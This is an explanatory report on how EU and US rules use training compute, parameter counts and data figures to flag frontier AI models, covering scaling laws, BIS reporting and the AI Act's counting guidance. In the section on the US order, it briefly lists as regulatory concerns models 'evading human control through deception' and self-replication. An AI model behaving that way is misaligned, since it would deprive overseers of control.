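# Training compute, parameter and data fields in EU and US rules for frontier AI models

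## What compute, parameter and data figures can tell a regulator

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to decide which models deserve special attention, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies had to report to the US government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". It has been binding on providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. California's Transparency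 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The rules differ in whether they also cover a model's size and training data. Such figures might let an official estimate what a model can do, or only show whether it has crossed a legal threshold, depending on how closely they relate to capability. That relationship is looser than a single threshold suggests.

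### Operations, parameters and tokens

A language model is a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly so that the model would give the actual next token a higher probability.

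Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The figure is the total number of operations, not the speed at which they run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days and the US threshold of 10^26 in about 116 days.

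For pretraining there is a well-known short cut:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6. In the forward pass, the model processes each token by multiplying each parameter by a value and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

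The 6ND shortcut is a decent approximation. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 5.04 × 10^23 operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the figure at 5.76 × 10^23, so the shortcut's estimate is about an eighth too low.

Other gaps can be larger:

- The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of text that the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, where this hardly matters. By their own formula, for a model whose internal vectors hold 8,192 numbers (the width of one 70-billion-parameter model from 2022), the omitted work equals the counted work at about 98,000 tokens.
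- Researchers do not all count N the same way. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the 2020 paper left out the parameters that encode vocabulary and position, while the 2022 paper included them. The difference is small for large models.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. N then has to be the active parameters, and a developer who discloses only the total gives a figure that overstates compute, perhaps many times over.
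- Reinforcement learning fits the formula badly. The model generates a great deal of text at roughly two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may train on only part of it.

### From compute to loss

To judge a model's danger from its training compute, a regulator has to infer loss from compute, benchmark scores from loss, and dangerous abilities from benchmark scores. Researchers understand the first step best.

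Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm and drop the minus sign; the average over many tokens is the loss. Lower is better. (Perplexity, a term common in the recent debate, is the same quantity before the logarithm.)

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

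L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text can't be predicted with certainty. The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. Both shrink slowly as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Those values were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a chart in the DeepMind team's paper. They refitted the same formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Two mistakes explained most of the discrepancy. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The DeepMind team's fitting program had also averaged errors instead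 of summing them, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs.

The original values implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected values imply about 20, in line with the original team's other two methods and the model it built.

That model was Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The loss rows below give the refitted formula's result for each model. MMLU is a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

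| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

An official who knew only the compute of these two models could not have distinguished them. Knowing N and D as well, the official could have said which was better but not by how much, because the estimated gap in loss is under 0.03 with the refitted formula and nearly 0.06 with the originally published values.

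The constants fitted in both papers are too dated to apply to a 2026 model. The formula has no term for better algorithms or better data, so an improvement in either changes the fitted values. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold, and they already saw signs that the trend bends at larger scales. All their runs also used less than one full pass over the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, so a token count alone omits a relevant factor, data quality.

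Developers' aims have also changed. The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers deliberately training small models far past that ratio because they are cheap to run. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement for the Chinchilla formula. In one test, which extrapolated far beyond the fitted runs, the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of the replacement. In another, with a fuller set of runs to fit, the two had similar errors.

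### From loss to scores, and from scores to danger

Loss describes the model at the end of pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength at that point. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent gain in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's loss figures as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who judged those models by loss alone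 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Comparing loss across developers is harder still, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token without making its models any better. Using more tokens per word also inflates D. Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think an auditor would catch that trick and worry more about subtler versions.

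Benchmark scores also have errors, since most tests stop being informative within months or years as models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks. The method makes no assumption about how capability grows with training compute. This is an advantage for measuring capability, but the relation between capability and compute still has to be fitted separately.

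A single score also averages over many skills, while a regulator worries about particular ones, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its loss was lower than Gopher's, but the two models produced about the same amount of toxic text unprompted. A dangerous ability also depends on things outside any exam, such as the tools a model can use and how well its safeguards hold.

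OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss as a shared measure across developers. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at the next level of loss, but writes that he does not know what they will be.

### Triggers and predictions

None of this makes compute useless. It does mean that a regulator can put the figure to two quite different uses.

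The first use is as a threshold trigger, a number above which a model or its developer comes under a legal duty. A trigger needs only one number and a counting rule. The rule has to settle matters such as whether post-training counts and what happens when one company fine-tunes another's model. The figure reported for a model does not have to be very precise, because an error of an eighth matters only if the model is close to the threshold.

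*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using compute only to identify models that may be risky. It argues that evaluations should then determine what, if anything, the developer must do about them. The research group Epoch AI also considers compute a useful proxy for capability, but warns that a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

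A threshold that catches too many models creates extra work, but later evaluations can screen out the extras. Missing a model is worse, because a model below the threshold may never reach those evaluations. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that frontier AI laws largely assume that more capable models come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies are turning to other methods. Because a threshold could miss models built with those methods, his objection has force even when the threshold is only a modest filter.

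The second use is capability prediction: an estimate, with a stated error, of what a model can do, made from facts about its training without testing it. This asks for a good deal more. A set of disclosures supports a prediction only if it supplies, or lets the regulator obtain, four things:

1. The inputs, split by training stage. An operation spent on reinforcement learning does not buy the same thing as one spent on pretraining, so two models with equal totals can differ widely. For pretraining the split should include active parameters and tokens.
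2. The developer's algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. This differs between companies and improves by a factor of several each year. One figure may not be enough, since some techniques pay off only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a method that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 operations might improve it fourfold at 10^25.
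3. A fitted relation between those inputs and some measure of capability, estimated on comparable models. A relation to a general index predicts a general score. To predict a dangerous ability, someone has to fit the relation to tests of that ability.
4. An error range, preferably from checking past predictions against models that played no part in the fit.

Recent experience suggests that the error range on a forecast should be wide. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz reports a suspicion that the acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement. He doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the test set is small. If the acceleration is real, a forecaster who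 had fitted a straight line to three years of good data would have underestimated the later pace by a factor of about seven.

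## The US executive order and its reporting survey, 2023 to 2025

Before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, only AI companies knew the details of their largest training runs. The US government usually learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it publicly, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models, and from anyone with a very large computing cluster.

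### Which models and clusters the order covered

The order's term for these models is "dual-use foundation models". Under the definition in the Federal Register (2023), such a model:

- has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels, as in pretraining);
- contains "at least tens of billions of parameters";
- is useful in a wide range of contexts; and
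- performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

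This definition is hard to apply before training because its last condition depends on what the model can do, which a company can't know for certain while planning the run. The parameter condition is easier to check but imprecise. "Tens of billions" has no exact lower limit, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count a mixture-of-experts model's total or active parameters.

The order therefore required the Secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations prevented developers from leaving out training done in integer arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers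 of models above this lower threshold would have had to report on their development plans, their protection of the model weights (the trained parameters) and their tests for dangerous capabilities.

For large language models, the parameter condition added almost nothing to the compute threshold. By the 6ND approximation, a model with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, roughly 600 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Any model that crossed the threshold through pretraining was therefore almost certain to be large enough. A biological model, however, could meet the compute threshold without meeting the parameter condition. One with 5 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens, yet fall short of "tens of billions" of parameters. The interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold,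 which suggests that compute was meant to decide such cases.

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26 operations as the threshold. The figure is about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as designed to capture future developments. In September 2024 the Commerce Department still thought it exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models in use. *Training Compute Thresholds* approves of the order's use of compute as a first filter, because crossing the threshold led to reporting and closer scrutiny rather than a ban or a licence.

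The reporting threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Chips in a real training run might sustain 40% of their theoretical maximum, so a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about a month. A cluster a quarter of the size would need less than four months, and its owner would not have had to report it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) therefore expected the threshold to miss some clusters able to train frontier models, but still considered it useful for identifying the main firms. A company that used a smaller cluster to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would still have had to report the model.

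### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS acted under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS regularly surveys industries under this power.

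The survey questions do not seem to be public, so the best evidence of their content is what officials and others said about them. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law-firm note that reports remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at an event of Stanford's Hoover Institution, the answers were supposed to give the government key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies and about safety testing. Three days after the survey went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) called safety test results the most important information that companies now had to report.

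According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), by October 2024 companies had reported their plans to train powerful models, the large clusters they possessed that were capable of training them, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

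None of these descriptions mentions a compute total, a parameter count or an amount of data. This is weak evidence that BIS did not ask for them, because press releases leave out detail and a company describing a planned run might well have given its size. BIS's surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, finances and research, and some include a few industry-specific questions, which could have covered any topic.

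### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS later called the January exercise a pilot. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a permanent version (Federal Register, 2024) that would have covered American citizens and residents, anyone located in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. They would have had to email BIS each quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the hardware threshold, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have replied with questions.

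| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of current activities and those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Corrections to an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS points out the gap |
| Answers to clarifying questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Confirmation that there is nothing new to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

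The proposal defined how to count operations more carefully than the order did. Many chips do a multiplication and the addition that follows it in a single step. BIS wanted each such step counted as two operations, as in the 6ND shortcut. If companies had been allowed to count it as one, a company could have counted a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 0.9 × 10^26 and avoided having to report it.

BIS also defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as examples, so a developer could not have ignored post-training. But BIS did not spell out whether the stages had to be added together. The order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the proposed rule applied to a training run above that figure. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining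 and later 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would have exceeded the order's threshold, but neither stage alone would have exceeded the proposed rule's. The definition of a training run as "any process" might have been wide enough to cover both stages together.

For clusters, BIS proposed raising the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Owners would measure capacity "without sparsity", meaning that they could ignore the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

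BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that responding would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or two weeks of one person's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that BIS had not justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports instead. The burden looks small for companies that can afford a training run of this size. Annual reports would have undermined the rule because each report covered only plans for the next six months, so half of each year's planned runs would have begun before they were reported.

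### What BIS would have asked about

BIS did not publish a questionnaire with the proposal. It listed four topics that its questions had to address:

1. The training and development of dual-use foundation models, both under way and planned, and the company's physical and digital safeguards for the training process.
2. Who owns and possesses the model weights, and how they are protected.
3. The results of red-team tests, with a description of what the company has done to meet safety objectives.
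4. Other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

None of the topics mentions training compute, parameter count or the amount of training data. The quarterly notice would have revealed that a run exceeded 10^26 operations, but a company could have complied without saying whether the figure was 1.1 × 10^26 or 10^27. The number of parameters appears only in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. That definition also requires "broad data" but doesn't specify an amount.

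The only quantity the order itself required companies to report was the total computing power available in each large cluster. BIS could have used this to roughly estimate a run's training compute, but only if it also knew the run's dates and how much of the cluster the run used. A cluster at the reporting threshold, devoted to one run for 90 days at 30% to 50% of its theoretical maximum, would perform 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^26 operations. BIS's four topics do not mention clusters, although the introduction to the proposed rule repeats the order's reporting duty.

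BIS could have asked for all of these figures. Its questions had to address the four topics but could go beyond them, and the first topic is broad enough to include the size of a planned run. In explaining the proposal, BIS also wrote that the government needed information about the "characteristics" of models under development, which would naturally include compute, parameters and data.

Leaving the list open would have let BIS change its questions as training methods changed, without writing a new rule each time. But companies had no fixed fields to fill in and no common definitions of terms such as active parameters or unique training tokens, so figures from two companies might not have been comparable even if BIS had asked both for the same ones. The public also could not tell which figures BIS would collect.

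### Early notice and late test results

Of the three sets of rules, only this one would have required companies to notify a regulator regularly about planned training runs. Six months' warning could be valuable, but the schedule did not guarantee it. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July. On a cluster at the hardware reporting threshold, a run just above 10^26 operations could have finished by early June, and BIS might not have had answers to its questions until mid-August. Companies normally plan runs of this size much further ahead, so this case is probably unusual.

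A bigger weakness is that the early notices would have contained little information for predicting a model's abilities. There are no test results before training, so any forecast has to rely on what is known about the developer's earlier models and on planned inputs such as parameters, tokens and the compute for each stage. The four topics leave out these inputs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have received test results once a model existed. These are better evidence for judging a finished model than a forecast from training inputs, since a test can check directly for a danger such as whether the model can help with a biological weapon. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the proposed rule, described the reporting as part of a system for identifying capabilities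 emerging at the frontier of AI research.

How useful the results would have been depends on the tests. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department research agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report whatever results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that the order did not require red-teaming, so a company that had run no tests had no results to report. The paper predicted that the reporting duty would still push companies to test, since none would want to look irresponsible to the regulator. That seems plausible for a handful of large firms, but it would not have made their tests comparable.

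BIS was nevertheless unusually well placed to study how to predict dangerous abilities from training inputs. It could compel rival developers to answer the same questions, and it was already collecting their test results. If it had also collected compute, parameters and tokens for each run, and got companies to use some common tests, it could have begun to fit the relation between inputs and abilities. Outsiders could not do this without the companies' private data. The sample would have been small, with at most 15 companies and perhaps a few qualifying runs each per year, so early forecasts would have needed wide error ranges.

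Independent researchers would not have been able to test the government's conclusions, because the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing or disclosing the reported information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS considered the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to hand over details that they would never publish.

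### Rescission

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The administration then directed agencies to review their actions under the old order and rescind any inconsistent with its new policy, according to the updated text of *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

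BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposed rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. There is no clear record of a formal withdrawal, and the rule is not among the nine completed Commerce Department actions listed in the government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for the 2025 fiscal year. With or without a formal withdrawal, the practical effect is much the same, because the order that required the reporting no longer exists.

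The Defense Production Act separately authorized BIS to survey AI companies, so repealing the order did not by itself end that power. However, Kendler (2024), in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told a Senate committee that the authority for such industry studies would expire unless Congress renewed it before 30 September 2025.

Neither BIS nor the Commerce Department seems to have explained what happened to the companies' answers to the January 2024 survey. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act rather than the order, so rescinding the order did not make them public. The 2026 federal arrangements for access to advanced models started from a new, formally voluntary framework.

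The threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the reporting ended, even though the order had introduced it as a stopgap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as a standard for additional scrutiny, which is too broad because the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the Biden administration also used a training-compute threshold in that rule to decide which model weights needed export controls. California's legislature later adopted 10^26 operations in its own definition of a frontier model.

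## The EU compute threshold and how compute is counted, 2024 to 2025

The European Union set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A company above it has to test its model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whereas a company above the American threshold only had to answer questions. An accurate count therefore matters more in the EU, and the European Commission, which enforces these parts of the AI Act, has explained how to count compute in much more detail than BIS did.

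### Presumption, notice and rebuttal

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a model enters this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

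The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", but it also calls for thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. An approximation is good enough for a trigger, but total compute alone is hardly a strong predictor, since Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with nearly the same total and had clearly different abilities.

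Article 52 requires the provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that the notice should include the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

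The Commission therefore learns whether a run used 1.1 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, a figure that BIS's proposed quarterly notice did not include. Parameter and token counts are not on the list, but some providers may disclose them anyway. A provider that estimated its compute as 6ND can hardly describe the calculation without giving N (parameters) and D (tokens), though one that counted chip-hours can leave them out.

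In the same notice, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, usually because it lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects the provider to include actual or forecast benchmark results, and mentions scaling analyses as a basis for forecasts. It strongly advises adding the number of parameters and training examples, the architecture, the training techniques, the expected use of tools and the context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

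This is the closest the notification procedure comes to capability prediction, because the Commission could check a forecast against the inputs behind it before the model exists. But providers choose which inputs to send, and only those who want to show that their model is comparatively weak have a reason to send any. These inputs would therefore be a poor basis for estimating what the strongest models can do.

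The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards, such as a promise to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, don't help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

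The law compares each model with the most advanced ones, so the same model could have high-impact capabilities one year and lack them the next. The European Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If a model only just crosses that threshold while its rivals use ten times as much compute, its provider therefore has a better case than in 2024 for arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

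### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
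- the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use; and
- the model's reach, meaning its numbers of business users and end users.

A scaling law takes parameters, tokens and compute as inputs, so Annex XIII contains much of what a forecaster would want. But it doesn't specify how to combine them or separate pretraining compute from compute used in later stages. Its only number is a threshold for reach, under which the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. The Commission has to form an overall judgement, and benchmark results would probably matter most because they measure capability directly. The Commission's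 AI Act Service Desk says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

Reach has little to do with capability, and a mediocre model can cause widespread harm if enough businesses depend on it. The Commission's research centre published an outside study of reach alone, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

After six months, a provider with new, detailed and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. It is not clear whether the Commission has designated any model. The Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it, and nobody has to notify it of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, however capable. It can demand the technical documentation that most providers must keep, but it first needs a reason to look at that model.

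### The lower line at 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to competently perform a wide range of tasks and sets no compute threshold for this classification. Under a recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission turned this into an indicative test, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

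The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and data in one number, but very different models can have the same training compute. By the 6ND shortcut, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter reaches it with 29 billion parameters and fewer than 600 billion tokens.

In two of the Commission's own examples, the larger model oddly falls below the threshold while the smaller one exceeds it. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and one with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

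The test is only indicative, so its flaws matter less. The Commission would still treat a model below the line as general-purpose if it could do a wide range of tasks well, and would exempt a model above the line that could only transcribe speech. The Commission proposed a different figure during its consultation, but changed it after deciding that its examples of models below 10^23, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

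### Which operations count

For the 10^23 line, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold it counts cumulative compute, a broader quantity, so one model can have two correct totals. The general rule for cumulative compute is to include everything that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then settle some particular cases:

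| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training of existing model weights that the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
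| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Counting discarded samples can raise the total substantially. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the model generates its own samples and they are equally long, generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units (at two operations per parameter per token) and training takes 10 × 6 = 60, for a total of 260. Counting only the 10 kept samples would give 80. The annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, but a model's attempts at training tasks seem to fall under the same rule.

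When a developer uses distillation, training a "student" model to imitate a stronger "parent", the student's total excludes the compute used to train the parent. This is the most important exclusion for anyone trying to infer capability from compute. Suppose the parent took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 500 billion active parameters. Generating a trillion tokens of private training data with it takes 10^24 FLOP, which counts toward the student's total. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those, takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The student's official total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, although some of its ability comes from a training run that used ten times the threshold.

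There are practical reasons to exclude the parent model's compute. If it counted, every small model distilled from a frontier model would fall under the heavier duties, and a developer using another company's model as the parent often wouldn't know how much compute it took to train. The exclusion of public synthetic data is easier to exploit, since a developer could lower its total by publishing the data it had generated. The Commission excludes this data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

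### Two ways of counting

Providers may use any method. The European Commission describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, N, by the length of the run in seconds, L, the chips' theoretical peak speed, H, and the average share of that speed achieved, U:

C = N × L × H × U

Take a run on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips that lasts 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The Commission uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for this chip. If the run achieves 40% of the peak, then

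C = 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP,

just above the threshold. At 35% the total would be 0.90 × 10^25, and the provider would have nothing to notify. Utilisation is also the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to check.

The architecture-based method counts the operations in one complete forward and backward pass and multiplies by the number of passes. For some large "dense" language models, in which every token passes through all the parameters, the Commission accepts the familiar shortcut, with P for parameters. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens comes to

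C ≈ 6PD = 6 × 1.2 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips work faster at lower precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may finish sooner, but its operation count stays the same. If it uses the hardware method, it has to use the higher peak speed for 8-bit work.

The two methods can give different totals for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. In the extreme case, this repeats the entire forward pass and raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission doesn't require providers to count the repeated work, and the 6PD formula omits it. A provider that takes U from its chips' measured activity would probably include it and report a total up to a third higher.

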